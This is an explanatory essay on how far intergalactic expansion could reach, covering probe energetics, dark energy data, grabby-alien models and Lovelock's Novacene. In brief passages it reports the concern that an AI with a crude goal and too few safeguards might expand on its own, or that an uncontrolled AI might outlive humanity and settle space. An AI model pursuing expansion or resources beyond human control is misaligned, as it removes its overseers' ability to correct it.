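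| Time to collect the launch energy | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes |

A fission probe launched at 80 per cent of light speed would weigh 32 million tons instead of 35 tons. The weight is almost as sensitive to the engine's efficiency. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a fission rocket gets 90 per cent of the possible energy out of its uranium, and call this perhaps the least conservative part of the design. At 50 per cent efficiency, which they think present reactor designs could exceed, the 35-ton probe would weigh about 3,500 tons.

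Another problem with the fission rocket is that it has to keep firing until only 30 grams are left, but a chain reaction needs at least hundreds of grams of uranium. A final stage of 30 kilograms would avoid this but make the rocket a thousand times heavier. Collecting the launch energy would then take three weeks instead of half an hour, which is still easily short enough for the plan to work. A probe might also do without most of its fuel by braking against the target galaxy's magnetic field, an option Armstrong and Sandberg left out to be cautious.

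### Dust and spare probes

At 99 per cent of light speed, a dust grain about a hundredth of a millimetre across hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive anything weaker and repair the damage. To expect one arrival, they need to launch

R = exp(d × A × ρ)

probes, where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the number of dangerous grains in a given volume. For the most distant galaxies and a cross-section of one square centimetre, R is about 31, which they raise to 40. Slower probes need fewer than two, because only larger and rarer grains can destroy them.

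A cross-section of one square centimetre is hard to believe for the heavier probes. At that width, 35 tons of uranium would form a needle 18 kilometres long. With a cross-section of 100 square centimetres, the needle would be only 180 metres long, but by the same formula it would take about 150 probes to get one to the most distant galaxies in its range. At one square metre, the number of probes needed has more than 200 digits, so a single unshielded probe would have almost no chance of arriving. Heavy probes would need shields, perhaps a light screen flying ahead to break up the dust grains.

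Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the plan. They warn that ten times as much large dust would make it difficult to get beyond the Local Group at all. Their own formula gives a less pessimistic result. That much dust would raise R to nearly 10¹⁵ for the most distant galaxies, but a probe could still go a tenth of the way, 1.3 billion light years, with the same 40 launches. About four million galaxies lie within that distance.

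Dust is much thicker inside the Milky Way, so they allow for launching from staging points several thousand light years outside it.

### Taking Mercury apart

The energy for the launches would come from a Dyson swarm of mirrors built from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. The mirrors could be far thinner, with struts to support them.

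1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. A tenth of the energy from the panels throws rock into space, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost.
3. Factories take five years to turn the rock into new collectors and place them in orbit.
4. The new collectors beam a third of the sunlight they catch back to Mercury as useful energy, which lifts more rock.

On these figures, a square kilometre of collectors can lift enough material in five years to build several hundred more. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of it removed in the last four years.

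They mention the problem of cooling the planet's core, but waste heat is a more general obstacle to that timetable. If nine tenths of the energy ended up as heat on Mercury, the planet would have to shed about 10²³ watts during those four years. To radiate that much, a surface of Mercury's size would have to reach some 12,000 K, twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. The machines would have to do nearly all the processing in orbit and lift the rock very efficiently, or else work much more slowly. Even if the job took 100,000 years, the expansion of space would put only one reachable galaxy in 50,000 out of reach in that time.

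### Six hours of sunlight

The title of *Eternity in six hours* comes from the fusion case. A 15-ton probe at 80 per cent of light speed has a kinetic energy of 9 × 10²⁰ joules. Two probes for each of 762 million galaxies makes 1.52 billion probes, with a combined energy of 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the swarm converts a third into useful power, and the launchers pass on half of that to the probes. They therefore receive a sixth of the Sun's output, or 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts, and

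1.37 × 10³⁰ ÷ 6.3 × 10²⁵ ≈ 21,600 seconds

which is six hours.

This is a measure of energy and not a practical launch schedule, which would require 70,000 launches a second. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest magnetic guns, but even one that accelerated its probes at 100,000 times the Earth's gravity would have to be 60 million kilometres long, about the distance from the Sun to Mercury. Lasers or particle beams could push probes without a barrel. A civilisation could also spread the launches over a thousand years and use a tiny share of its power.

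If nobody can build a replicator lighter than Freitas's 500-ton design, every probe becomes about 17 million times heavier. Collecting the energy would then take 938 years with fission, 4,390 with antimatter and 11,400 with fusion, assuming the heavier probes needed no more spares. These times are still short, but fission would be limited by uranium rather than energy, because the probes would need about 40,000 times as much uranium as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate Mercury contains. A civilisation with heavy replicators would therefore have to use another fuel or settle for far fewer galaxies.

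### Straight to every galaxy

Hart and Tipler's settlers moved from star to star. Armstrong and Sandberg would instead send a probe directly to each galaxy. A probe coasts between galaxies, so a longer journey takes more time but no more launch energy. Each replicator would build a swarm where it landed and send slower probes to the stars around it. Every star could be reached in two or three rounds of copying, while crossing the Milky Way in short hops takes 20,000. With so few rounds, copying errors would be less likely to build up, and a cap on the number of generations would no longer stop the probes halfway.

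A coasting probe slows down, however, because the expansion of space reduces its momentum. If launched at half the speed of light, it will have slowed to 28 per cent of the speed of light by the time distances have doubled. Ord considers craft that stop at galaxies along the way and set off again at full speed. Their reach is proportional to their speed, so at half the speed of light they can travel 8.2 billion light years, twice as far as a coasting probe, and visit eight times as many galaxies. The difference is much smaller at 99 per cent of light speed, where a coasting probe gets about four fifths as far as one that makes stops.

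### Ord's limits, and the cost of waiting

Ord estimates that the affectable universe, which has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, contains about 20 billion galaxies. That is less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe. The edge of the affectable universe moves inwards in comoving coordinates by about a light year each year, putting about three more galaxies permanently out of reach. The observable universe grows, bringing the matter of about 25 more galaxies into view each year, but we can never affect any of them.

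Travellers can go only half as far, to 8.2 billion light years, before they permanently lose contact with the Earth, because their signals have to travel the same distance back. About two billion galaxies lie within that range.

Ord's count of 20 billion galaxies is almost five times the 4.13 billion that Armstrong and Sandberg give for their fastest probes. Ord uses the distance that light can cover, while their probes start slightly slower and lose speed on the way. His radius is 16.5 billion light years and theirs is 13.3 billion, which makes his volume 1.9 times as large. He also uses a newer survey with about 2.2 times as many galaxies in a given volume, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright ones. Together these differences bring the total to about 17 billion, which Ord rounds up to 20 billion. Much of the difference therefore consists of faint galaxies, which have fewer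 stars than bright ones.

Ord also calculates how a late start would shrink the number of galaxies within reach:

| Delay before setting out | Share of the galaxies still reachable |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group |

These shares are much the same for any speed above about 2 per cent of light speed. After some 150 billion years, even light could no longer cross from the Local Group to its nearest neighbours, and every other group would be isolated too. Settlers travelling close to the speed of light could reach half the galaxies within 30 billion years and 99 per cent within 100 billion, before this isolation set in and while many stars were still shining.

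At Ord's rate, losing 1 per cent of the galaxies takes about 50 million years. A delay of that length is therefore worthwhile for a civilisation already nearly certain to expand if it raises the chance of success by one percentage point. If the chance starts at only 50 per cent, the same gain justifies a delay of 100 million years. Bostrom based his figure of over 10 million years on the limited life of the stars, and it is the better guide if settlers can use only starlight. Ord points out that stars release less than a thousandth of their mass as light, while matter falling towards a black hole releases 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. Settlers who could use that energy would lose little by arriving late.

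Both figures leave out whatever might go wrong during the wait. A civilisation with a one in a million chance of dying out each year has about a 1% chance of dying out within 10,000 years, and would almost certainly die out within 50 million. Other civilisations might also take the galaxies first. The calculation counts only galaxies, so it leaves out the people who die waiting and the possibility that a society's values change beyond recognition in that time.

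But waiting can also lead to better ships. The reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed, so going from 50 to 51 per cent of light speed adds 6 per cent. That would make up for about 300 million years of delay.

### Why the limit depends on dark energy

Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If dark energy is constant, w is exactly −1. If w is constant but larger than −1, the scale of space eventually grows as

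a(t) ∝ t^(2/(3(1 + w)))

as long as dark energy dominates. Light then covers a finite comoving distance only if the exponent is more than 1, which means that w is below −1/3. At w = −0.9 the exponent is 6.7, and most of the universe stays out of reach. If w is above −1/3, the expansion slows down and light can eventually reach any galaxy. And if w stays below −1, dark energy grows denser until it tears galaxies, planets and atoms apart at a definite date, an ending known as the Big Rip.

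Since w may change over time, astronomers usually fit their data with

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where a is 1 today, w₀ is the present value and wₐ describes the change. Constant dark energy has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, illustrate the alternative with w₀ = −0.75 and wₐ = −0.85. On those values w was about −1.2 when distances were half what they are today, and it will be just above −1/3 when they are half as large again. In this model the present acceleration is temporary.

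### Is dark energy weakening?

The main evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey in Arizona that measures distances to galaxies with 5,000 optical fibres. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart. Astronomers can calculate that distance using the background radiation, then use it as a ruler to measure how fast space has expanded at different times. DESI's March 2025 results used 14 million galaxies and quasars. The measured distances to galaxies seen as they were up to about eight billion years ago are about 2 per cent shorter than they would be if dark energy were constant.

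Astronomers measure the strength of such a mismatch in sigma. Chance would produce one at least as large as 3 sigma about once in 370 tries, and one at least as large as 5 sigma, the usual standard for a discovery, about once in 1.7 million. DESI's distances and the background radiation together favour changing dark energy at 3.1 sigma, according to *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026). Adding data on supernovae, which are exploding stars of known brightness, gave 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the collection used. The highest figure came from the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae.

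That preference has since fallen from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma, after astronomers recalibrated the brightness of those supernovae. Revisions to another collection, Union, lowered its result from 3.8 to 3.4 sigma. With newer maps of the background radiation from the South Pole Telescope, two of the three main supernova collections gave less than 3 sigma, according to *SPT-3G D1* (2026). The effect could be a calibration error that astronomers are gradually removing, but a real effect can also weaken as the data improve.

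The Dark Energy Survey can also test the idea without supernovae or the background radiation, by measuring how galaxies cluster and how gravity bends their light. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), the survey's own analysis, combines these measurements with DESI's distance measurements and finds only a 1.7 sigma departure from constant dark energy. The University of Cambridge, whose researchers took part in the survey, described its six-year results as broadly consistent with the standard model. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) described the survey's final results as not quite fitting the leading theory, and a mismatch of a few sigma is consistent with both descriptions.

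*Supernovae Unite* (2026) merges the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae with another large collection. On their own, the merged supernovae are consistent with constant dark energy. Combined with the other data, they still favour a change, with w₀ at about −0.86 and wₐ at −0.60. DESI's 2025 results with the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae were further from constant dark energy, with w₀ at −0.75 and wₐ at −0.86.

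Experts disagree about the DESI result. In Schilling (2026), *Dark energy could be fading*, the Edinburgh astrophysicist Catherine Heymans calls herself very convinced by it. George Efstathiou of Cambridge notes that the team puts the chance of a fluke at one in 50,000, but says he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong. That chance corresponds to the highest 2025 figure. The revised results of 3.2 to 3.4 sigma put it between one in 700 and one in 1,500.

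Lahav and Shah belong to both survey teams, and they reach the old Scottish verdict of "Not Proven". In favour of changing dark energy, they point out that supernovae, galaxies and the background radiation each fit constant dark energy but imply different amounts of matter. Constant dark energy also requires the three kinds of neutrino to have a combined mass below 0.048 electronvolts, but laboratory experiments put it above 0.058. Against a change, they note that fitting a single unchanging value of w gives about −0.97, which would be an odd coincidence if w had moved from well below −1 to well above it. The simplest theories of changing dark energy also don't allow w below −1.

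They also explain why 3.2 sigma is weaker evidence than it sounds. Once the comparison penalises the changing dark energy model for its extra flexibility, the odds in its favour are about five to one. They expect the Rubin Observatory in Chile to record about a hundred times as many supernovae as astronomers have now. If the best-fitting values stay where they are, those observations could settle within a few years whether dark energy has changed.

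Confirming that dark energy has weakened over the last few billion years would not settle how far we can go. Every measurement concerns the past, and the formula for w is a straight line that astronomers chose for convenience. Dark energy could still level off at a new constant value, and then there would again be a limit, only further out.

### If the expansion slows, or reverses

With Lahav and Shah's illustrative values, matter again becomes the main influence on the expansion in about six billion years. Space keeps expanding forever, but ever more slowly. If the straight line holds that far ahead, light leaving the Earth today passes Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years in roughly 30 billion years. After about 160 billion years it reaches the edge of the region we can observe now and continues beyond it. That region contains over twenty times as many galaxies as the affectable universe.

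No galaxy would then become permanently unreachable, so Ord's loss rate would no longer be a reason to avoid delay, though waiting would still waste starlight and time. Ord doubts that unlimited reach would mean unlimited resources, because most matter may decay before anyone arrives. Expanding civilisations, however rare, would also eventually meet one another, and each would end up with a finite share. He thinks Dyson's plan for endless thought might just become possible again.

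A collapse is a more remote possibility. Mustapha Ishak, a cosmologist on the DESI team, says in WBHM's *Dark energy is weakening and the universe could (eventually) collapse, study says* that it is "back to the table". Weakening dark energy would not reverse the expansion on its own. Lahav and Shah say the universe could collapse if dark energy became negative, or if the universe were closed and dark energy decayed, but that the data favour neither.

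Their example of negative dark energy shows what a collapse would change. In it, matter has 1.3 times the critical density (the density at which space is flat) and dark energy has −0.3 times that density. It can't be our universe, because it would be only 8.5 billion years old today, younger than the oldest stars. It would last another 45 billion years, and in that time light could cover about 51 billion light years on the comoving grid, three times Ord's limit. Settlers could reach far more galaxies than under constant dark energy, but they would have billions of years to use them instead of trillions, and the sky would be heating up. Those who planned to save their energy for a colder universe would have to use it before the collapse.

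## 2014 to 2026: whether other civilisations are already expanding

The counts of reachable galaxies assume that nobody else will be using them when we arrive. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, by the physicist S. Jay Olson (2015), dropped that assumption. In his model, which he first circulated in 2014, civilisations appear at random places, and each expands as a sphere at constant speed until it runs into others. He borrowed the geometry from the physics of phase transitions, where bubbles of a new state appear at random and grow until they fill everything.

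### Growing spheres and short warnings

How full the universe is depends mainly on two numbers: the rate f at which expanding civilisations appear in a given volume, and the speed v at which they spread. The share of the universe still empty at time t is

g(t) = exp[−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′]

where V is the comoving volume that a civilisation born at time t′ has filled by time t. The integral is the average number of spheres that would cover a random point if they could pass through one another. When that average is one, some points lie inside two or three spheres and 37 per cent lie inside none. When it is three, 5 per cent of space is still empty.

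The speed at which civilisations spread matters more than how common they are, because the volume they fill, V, grows with the cube of their speed, v. Civilisations that spread at 1 per cent of the speed of light would have to be 125,000 times as common to fill as much space as those that spread at 50 per cent.

In Olson's main example, roughly one expanding civilisation appears every billion years in a cube 4.6 billion light years wide. Each spreads at half the speed of light, and a region looks different 100 million years after the first probes pass. Civilisations would occupy about 88 per cent of the universe by now, and observers almost everywhere in the rest of it could see them approaching. We see none, which counts against this example.

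The lack of visible expansion doesn't count against faster civilisations. In Olson's second example, they spread at 94 per cent of the speed of light, appear half as often as in the first, and take 800 million years to change a region visibly. They would fill 98.8 per cent of the universe, yet only 2.5 per cent of the remaining places could see them.

To see why, suppose that a civilisation starts a billion light years away and that space is not stretching. If it spreads at half the speed of light, its light reaches us a billion years before its probes do. At 90 per cent of light speed, the warning is only 111 million years. If it also takes 100 million years to change anything we could see, the warning falls to 11 million years. The stretching of space shortens the warning further, because each region the probes pass moves away from us before it visibly changes. In extreme cases, the visible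 edge spreads faster than light, although no probe does.

Olson chose appearance rates that leave part of the universe empty today, so we can't use his examples to estimate how common expanding civilisations are. An estimate requires some evidence about when they appear.

### Hard steps and our early date

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) looked for that evidence in Earth's history. They started from Brandon Carter's 1983 model, in which evolution has to get through several hard steps, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet lasts. The chance of completing n such steps within a time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since the 1950s, because a human cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to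 become cancerous.

With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another has a million times the chance of producing advanced life. About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last 2,000 times as long. If their planets are habitable, most advanced life should appear in the distant future, and we are very early. Hanson and colleagues calculate that we are among the first 1 per cent to appear if some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years and small stars are as suitable as large ones. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, with six hard steps we would be in roughly the first tenth.

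They explain why we appeared so early by proposing a deadline for new civilisations to arise. If expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, no others can arise later in empty space, even on planets whose long-lived stars would otherwise have given them time. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore live early.

### Estimates from three numbers

Their model has three parameters, and each has its own evidence:

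| Parameter | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hard steps | Timing of events on Earth | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| How soon expanding civilisations appear | Humanity's date, which they treat as typical | Within about a factor of two |
| Speed of expansion | No sign of others in the sky | Over half the speed of light |

Carter's model gives a way to estimate the number of hard steps. On planets where evolution succeeds, n hard steps divide the available time into n + 1 gaps of the same average length, however difficult each step is. The Earth has about 5.4 billion years in which complex life could evolve, with 1.1 billion still to go. If the remaining time is a typical gap, there were 3.9 steps. Life began about 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable, and taking that as the typical gap gives 12.5 steps. Six is a rough compromise between these estimates, which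 differ by a factor of three and each rest on a single gap.

The date at which humanity exists counts as evidence even if we never expand. Hanson and colleagues compare this to judging a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump on it. The inference works only if we are the kind of species that might begin to expand within about ten million years, and if nothing makes our time or place unusual.

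The estimate of expansion speed rests on the fact that we see no other civilisations. On average, civilisations in the model start out when others already hold a third to a half of the universe. If those others spread slowly, we would see them as discs in the sky, mostly much larger than the full moon. If they spread quickly, most places from which they would be visible have already been taken over, so the remaining observers see none. In one example, with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, at least three quarters of civilisations can already see another when they start out. Our empty sky would be unusual in that case, so the evidence favours higher speeds.

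From these estimates, Hanson and colleagues conclude that expanding civilisations now hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the density of galaxies they assume, this means the civilisations start roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light years apart. If our descendants expand, they will meet another civilisation in about 200 million to two billion years.

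The model also limits how many quiet civilisations there can be. Suppose that one civilisation in R expands, and that each of the others lasts a million years. R must be over 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, and over ten million for us to expect one there now. If R is that high and we are typical, our own chance of expanding is less than one in ten million, so people who hope to hear from neighbours have reason to be pessimistic about our future in space.

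### Are we really early?

All of this depends on whether the time at which we appeared needs explaining. In *Solar Hegemony* (2025), the Columbia astronomer David Kipping proposed another explanation, that small, dim stars called red dwarfs rarely host observers like us. This would explain why we orbit a larger star, even though red dwarfs often have Earth-sized planets at a suitable distance. It would also explain why we live near the start of an era of starlight that should last some ten trillion years.

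Hanson and colleagues had already replied to this type of objection in 2021. They found that it works only if small stars are almost completely excluded, not just treated as much less suitable. Flares and the loss of an atmosphere might stop life from developing as it did on Earth, but it could develop in another way, for example on a world covered by ocean. The reply is weaker against Kipping, whose statistical argument from where and when we find ourselves doesn't depend on knowing what is wrong with red dwarfs.

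Still, excluding red dwarfs leaves the orange stars, which are a little smaller than the Sun and can last several times as long. If intelligent life requires six hard steps, we would still look early. The chance of arriving this early rises to about one in ten only if no planet stays habitable for more than about 10 billion years, and a coincidence of that size hardly needs many alien civilisations to explain it.

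The hard steps are also in dispute. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues from the shared history of life and the Earth's surface that beings like us were more probable than Carter's model implies. If complex animals appeared late because they had to wait for oxygen, for example, extra time beyond that wait would not have multiplied their chance of appearing. The paper offers a testable alternative but does not claim to have refuted the model. Fewer hard steps would weaken the puzzle, but Hanson and colleagues still put us in the first 1 per cent if small stars are fully habitable and some planets last a trillion years. Removing the puzzle completely requires both few hard steps and short-lived planets.

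The puzzle also assumes that we are a random draw from all the advanced life that will ever exist. Carter's doomsday argument makes a similar assumption about people, and anyone who rejects that assumption has reason to be wary of this one.

### Perhaps there is nobody

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord gave a simpler explanation of why we see no other civilisations in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). According to the summary in Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), our uncertainty about biology is so large that we may plausibly be alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe.

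An invented example shows how uncertainty can do this. Suppose there are 10²² stars, and the chance of a civilisation at each one lies somewhere between 1 and 10⁻⁴⁰, with every power of ten equally likely. The average of those chances is about 1 per cent, which suggests 10²⁰ civilisations, but that average comes almost entirely from the optimistic end of the range. The chance is below 10⁻²² in 18 of the 40 powers of ten, so there is a 45 per cent probability that civilisations are too rare for us to expect even one.

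If the lack of visible neighbours rules out every chance above 10⁻¹¹, or about one civilisation per large galaxy, that figure rises to 62 per cent, because 18 of the remaining 29 powers of ten correspond to an empty universe. An empty sky is therefore not a paradox for someone who began with this much uncertainty.

This explanation accounts for the silence without any unseen expansion, but it does not explain why we appeared so early. Hanson and colleagues' model explains both, but it assumes that civilisations expand and that we are typical. If the argument that we are early fails, there is little reason to prefer their model to the simpler explanation.

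### What infrared searches exclude

Astronomers on the Ĝ survey used data from NASA's WISE satellite to look for the waste heat of civilisations that capture much of a galaxy's starlight. Ivliev reports that they found no obvious case.

This is good evidence against civilisations that use most of a galaxy's light, at least in the galaxies the survey covered. It provides little evidence about a civilisation that uses a hundredth of the light, since ordinary dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared. The survey also shows distant galaxies as they were long ago. A galaxy 500 million light years away could have filled with collectors 400 million years ago, and we would not know for another 100 million years.

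Olson expected surveys of nearby galaxies to find nothing, because fast-expanding civilisations must be rare if any part of the universe is still empty, and the nearest should be very far away. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord would expect the same result. We therefore can't use the infrared searches to tell whether the universe is half full or empty except for us.

Hanson and colleagues also considered civilisations that change their galaxies only slightly. In that case, what we see in the sky doesn't limit how fast they could be expanding, and astronomers might find the edges of their territory as long circular arcs.

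### Reasons to go, and reasons to stay

The models start from the assumption that some civilisations will want to expand. Olson thinks that once a civilisation has reached the limits of technology at home, it can do more only by using more matter and energy. The accelerating expansion of the universe gives it a reason to hurry. He adds that an artificial intelligence with a crude goal, switched on without enough safeguards, might expand even though no one had chosen expansion.

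Hanson and colleagues rely less on motives. They point out that species and cultures on Earth have tended to spread into new territory when they could, and that those that did so left more descendants. They concede that this tendency is not a law of nature. But even if most civilisations stayed home, a few that expanded could have an enormous effect, and Olson notes that starting an expansion may take no more than one self-replicating probe. Hart's argument about exceptions, which Tipler later applied to machines, thus holds for expansion between galaxies as well as between stars.

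It is harder to say what the founders would get out of it. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated how many messages a colony can exchange with home. He started from the radius of the affectable universe, R_max, which he puts at 16.6 billion light years. A flight at speed v (as a share of light speed) to a colony at distance R uses up R/v of this, since that is how far light would have gone in the meantime. Each later message, in either direction, uses up another R. The greatest distance that allows n messages is therefore

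Rₙ = v R_max / (1 + vn)

With n = 1, the colony can report its arrival and nothing more. The share of the final territory from which even this is possible is 1/(1 + v)³, which is a half when v is 26 per cent of the speed of light and falls to an eighth as v approaches the speed of light. Colonies nearer home can exchange more messages. One in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, could exchange about 70 with the Milky Way before contact ended permanently.

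Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that even a machine that cared only about its home planet would gather resources from across the cosmos, to calculate better plans and build stronger defences. Olson points out that this motive disappears beyond R₁, because nothing can return from there. Expansion would continue past that distance only if the founders valued distant colonies for their own sake, or if the colonists in each new galaxy had their own reasons to settle the next. The second is more robust, because it doesn't require anyone to keep the same goals for billions of years.

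In May 2026 Sergey Popov published an argument that intelligent machines would make expansion less likely. According to Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, Popov argues that civilisations hand more of their decisions to AI as they become too complicated for their members to manage. If people want a galactic empire mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI would advise against it as a waste.

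Ivliev accepts the point about empires, but replies that a rational AI would still want backups. What is rational depends on a civilisation's goals, and many goals give it a reason to survive a disaster at home. He puts the condition for sending probes as

pV > c

where p is the chance of such a disaster in a billion years, V is the value of surviving it, and c is the cost of the programme. He expects c to be tiny. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light has about as much energy as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre near the Earth in nine hours. A civilisation that launched one probe a year could send one to each of the 10,000 or so nearest star systems in 10,000 years.

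His formula leaves out the probability that the backup would work. If a probe has a one-in-a-million chance of restoring what the disaster destroyed, the left side is a million times smaller. An archive that nobody can read saves very little, and a probe able to rebuild a civilisation might also become a rival to it. Still, probes cost little enough that some civilisations would probably send them, and Popov's argument holds only if nearly all of them refuse.

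Ivliev expects this kind of expansion to be quiet, with small machines that stay dormant for long periods, copy themselves only under strict limits and use little power. Infrared surveys would miss them, so he too recommends searching the solar system. But he also argues that civilisations have different values, so they would not all refuse to expand. By the same reasoning, if many do expand, some will probably be loud. Ivliev himself concludes that the most likely reason for the silence is that no old civilisation within reach of us ever developed AI-run industry in space.

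### What rivals do to the value of our own expansion

On Hanson and colleagues' figures, rivals would limit our descendants to thirty million galaxies at most, roughly a thousandth of the number in the affectable universe. Rivals also increase the loss from delay. Suppose that others are approaching from every side and would meet us in a billion years. If we started ten million years late, we would meet them closer to home and lose about 1.5 per cent of our territory, compared with 0.2 per cent from the expansion of space alone.

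But the galaxies that we lose to a rival do not go to waste, and neither would the rest of our territory if we never expanded. Let r be the share of our galaxies that others would use in our absence, and q the value they would get from a galaxy, compared with what we would get. The value we add is then only

1 − rq

of the total value of our territory. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, a post in a series on alien civilisations, estimates r at 84 per cent or more, while the calculation of anthropic effects on the Fermi question implied about 70 per cent. With r at 84 per cent, the result depends almost entirely on q:

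| What others would make of a galaxy | Value we add, as a share of our territory's total |
|---|---|
| Something as bad as ours is good | 184% |
| Nothing of value | 100% |
| Half as much value as we would | 58% |
| The same value | 16% |
| Twice as much value | −68% |

In the last row, our expansion does harm because it keeps better settlers out. In the first row, it is worth more than it would be in an empty universe because it also keeps worse settlers out. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* suggests that aliens, or an uncontrolled AI that outlived humanity, might settle space with worse results than our descendants would.

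The estimate of 84 per cent rests on a disputed theory of rational choice, in which our own decisions are evidence about what similar civilisations decide elsewhere. It also assumes that many other civilisations exist. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that there may well be none, in which case r would be zero and the discount would vanish. Someone who gives that a 50 per cent probability, and otherwise accepts the 84 per cent estimate and thinks other civilisations would create as much value with the same territory, should expect us to add 58 per cent of our territory's total value.

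*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the introduction to the same series, suggests that if other civilisations would take most of the galaxies and use them about as well as we would, preventing extinction matters less than improving the civilisation we would spread. The series assumes similar value on the basis of the principle of mediocrity, which is a reasonable starting point when we know of only one civilisation, but very weak evidence about what the others would do with a galaxy.

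## 2019: Lovelock's argument that machines will carry intelligence into the cosmos

In *Novacene*, which appeared three weeks before his hundredth birthday in July 2019, James Lovelock was sure that only the Earth has produced beings who understand the cosmos. He argued that machines will soon surpass these beings and may spread understanding to the stars. The book is short and has no references. Appleyard, Lovelock's co-author, recalls in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* that the first draft baffled the publisher. He spent three months cutting and organising it.

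### A planet that regulates itself

Lovelock trained as a chemist and worked outside universities for most of his life. In 1957 he invented a detector so sensitive that it could find traces of industrial chemicals in the air almost anywhere on Earth. NASA later asked him how to look for life on Mars, and he suggested examining its atmosphere. On a dead planet, the gases have long since finished reacting with one another, as they have on Mars. But Earth's air is full of oxygen, which would gradually disappear if living things did not keep making it.

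Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed this observation into the Gaia theory in the 1970s. By Lovelock's figures, the Sun has grown 20 per cent brighter over the past 3.5 billion years, which should have heated the Earth's surface to about 50°C. The actual average is about 15°C. He attributed the difference to living things, which have taken carbon dioxide out of the air and buried much of it as chalk and limestone.

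Biologists objected that plants and microbes cannot plan a climate. Lovelock and Andrew Watson replied in 1983 with Daisyworld, a computer model of a planet with only black and white daisies. Black daisies absorb sunlight, so they do well when it is cold, and they warm the planet. As the star brightens, white daisies, which reflect sunlight, spread and cool the planet. The temperature stays fairly steady without any planning by the daisies.

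Meehan Crist notes in *Our Cyborg Progeny*, in the London Review of Books, that Watson later favoured a different explanation for the Earth's stable climate. Complex life could evolve only on a planet whose climate stayed stable, so anyone who looks back will find a stable past, even if that stability was luck. This is the selection effect in the weak anthropic principle. If Watson is right, the Earth's past stability does not guarantee that living things will keep the planet cool in future, and *Novacene* assumes that they can.

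### The argument in five steps

Lovelock moves quickly between topics, but the main argument runs as follows.

1. The Earth is the only place that has produced beings who understand the cosmos.
2. Machines that design and build their own successors will develop from present AI, and will think about 10,000 times faster than people.
3. Electronic life cannot arise from raw chemistry, so it always needs biological life to build its ancestors.
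4. Both kinds of life need a cool Earth, and biological life keeps it cool. The machines will therefore protect biological life, and there will be no war.
5. The machines will take over the task of understanding the cosmos, and may begin a process that leads to an intelligent universe.

Lovelock calls the machines "cyborgs", although they have no flesh. His main example of their ancestors is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi in 2017 by playing against itself. In an extract reprinted in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* (2019), Lovelock points out that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while the best conventional program examined 70 million. He takes this difference as a sign of something like intuition.

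Lovelock thought that electronic minds could in theory be a million times faster than ours, but that 10,000 times was more realistic, roughly how much faster he thought people were than plants. He joked that a flight to Australia would feel like 3,000 years to an electronic mind. That figure fits the million-fold speed, which he had just called improbable. At 10,000 times our speed, a 24-hour flight would feel like 27 years. Even at that slower rate of thought, a 42-year flight to the nearest star at a tenth of the speed of light would feel like 420,000 years, so the travellers would presumably switch themselves off.

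The third step is the most plausible. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus, in *James Lovelock*, that nature does not supply the parts for electronics, such as ultrafine wires of pure, unbroken metal. A living cell can start from something simpler that already copies itself, but the first microchip has to be made in a factory. There might be other ways to build a fast mind without biology, but nobody has found one that could assemble itself on a bare planet.

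Lovelock is much more cautious about the last step. In the Nautilus extract he writes that the machines will "perhaps" start the process, and that there may be "a small chance" that they will complete the purpose of the universe, "whatever that may be". He suggests that the final objective of intelligent life is perhaps "the transformation of the cosmos into information". He doesn't describe a spacecraft, estimate how fast the machines would spread or calculate the energy they would need, although Freitas, Tipler, and Armstrong and Sandberg had all already published such figures.

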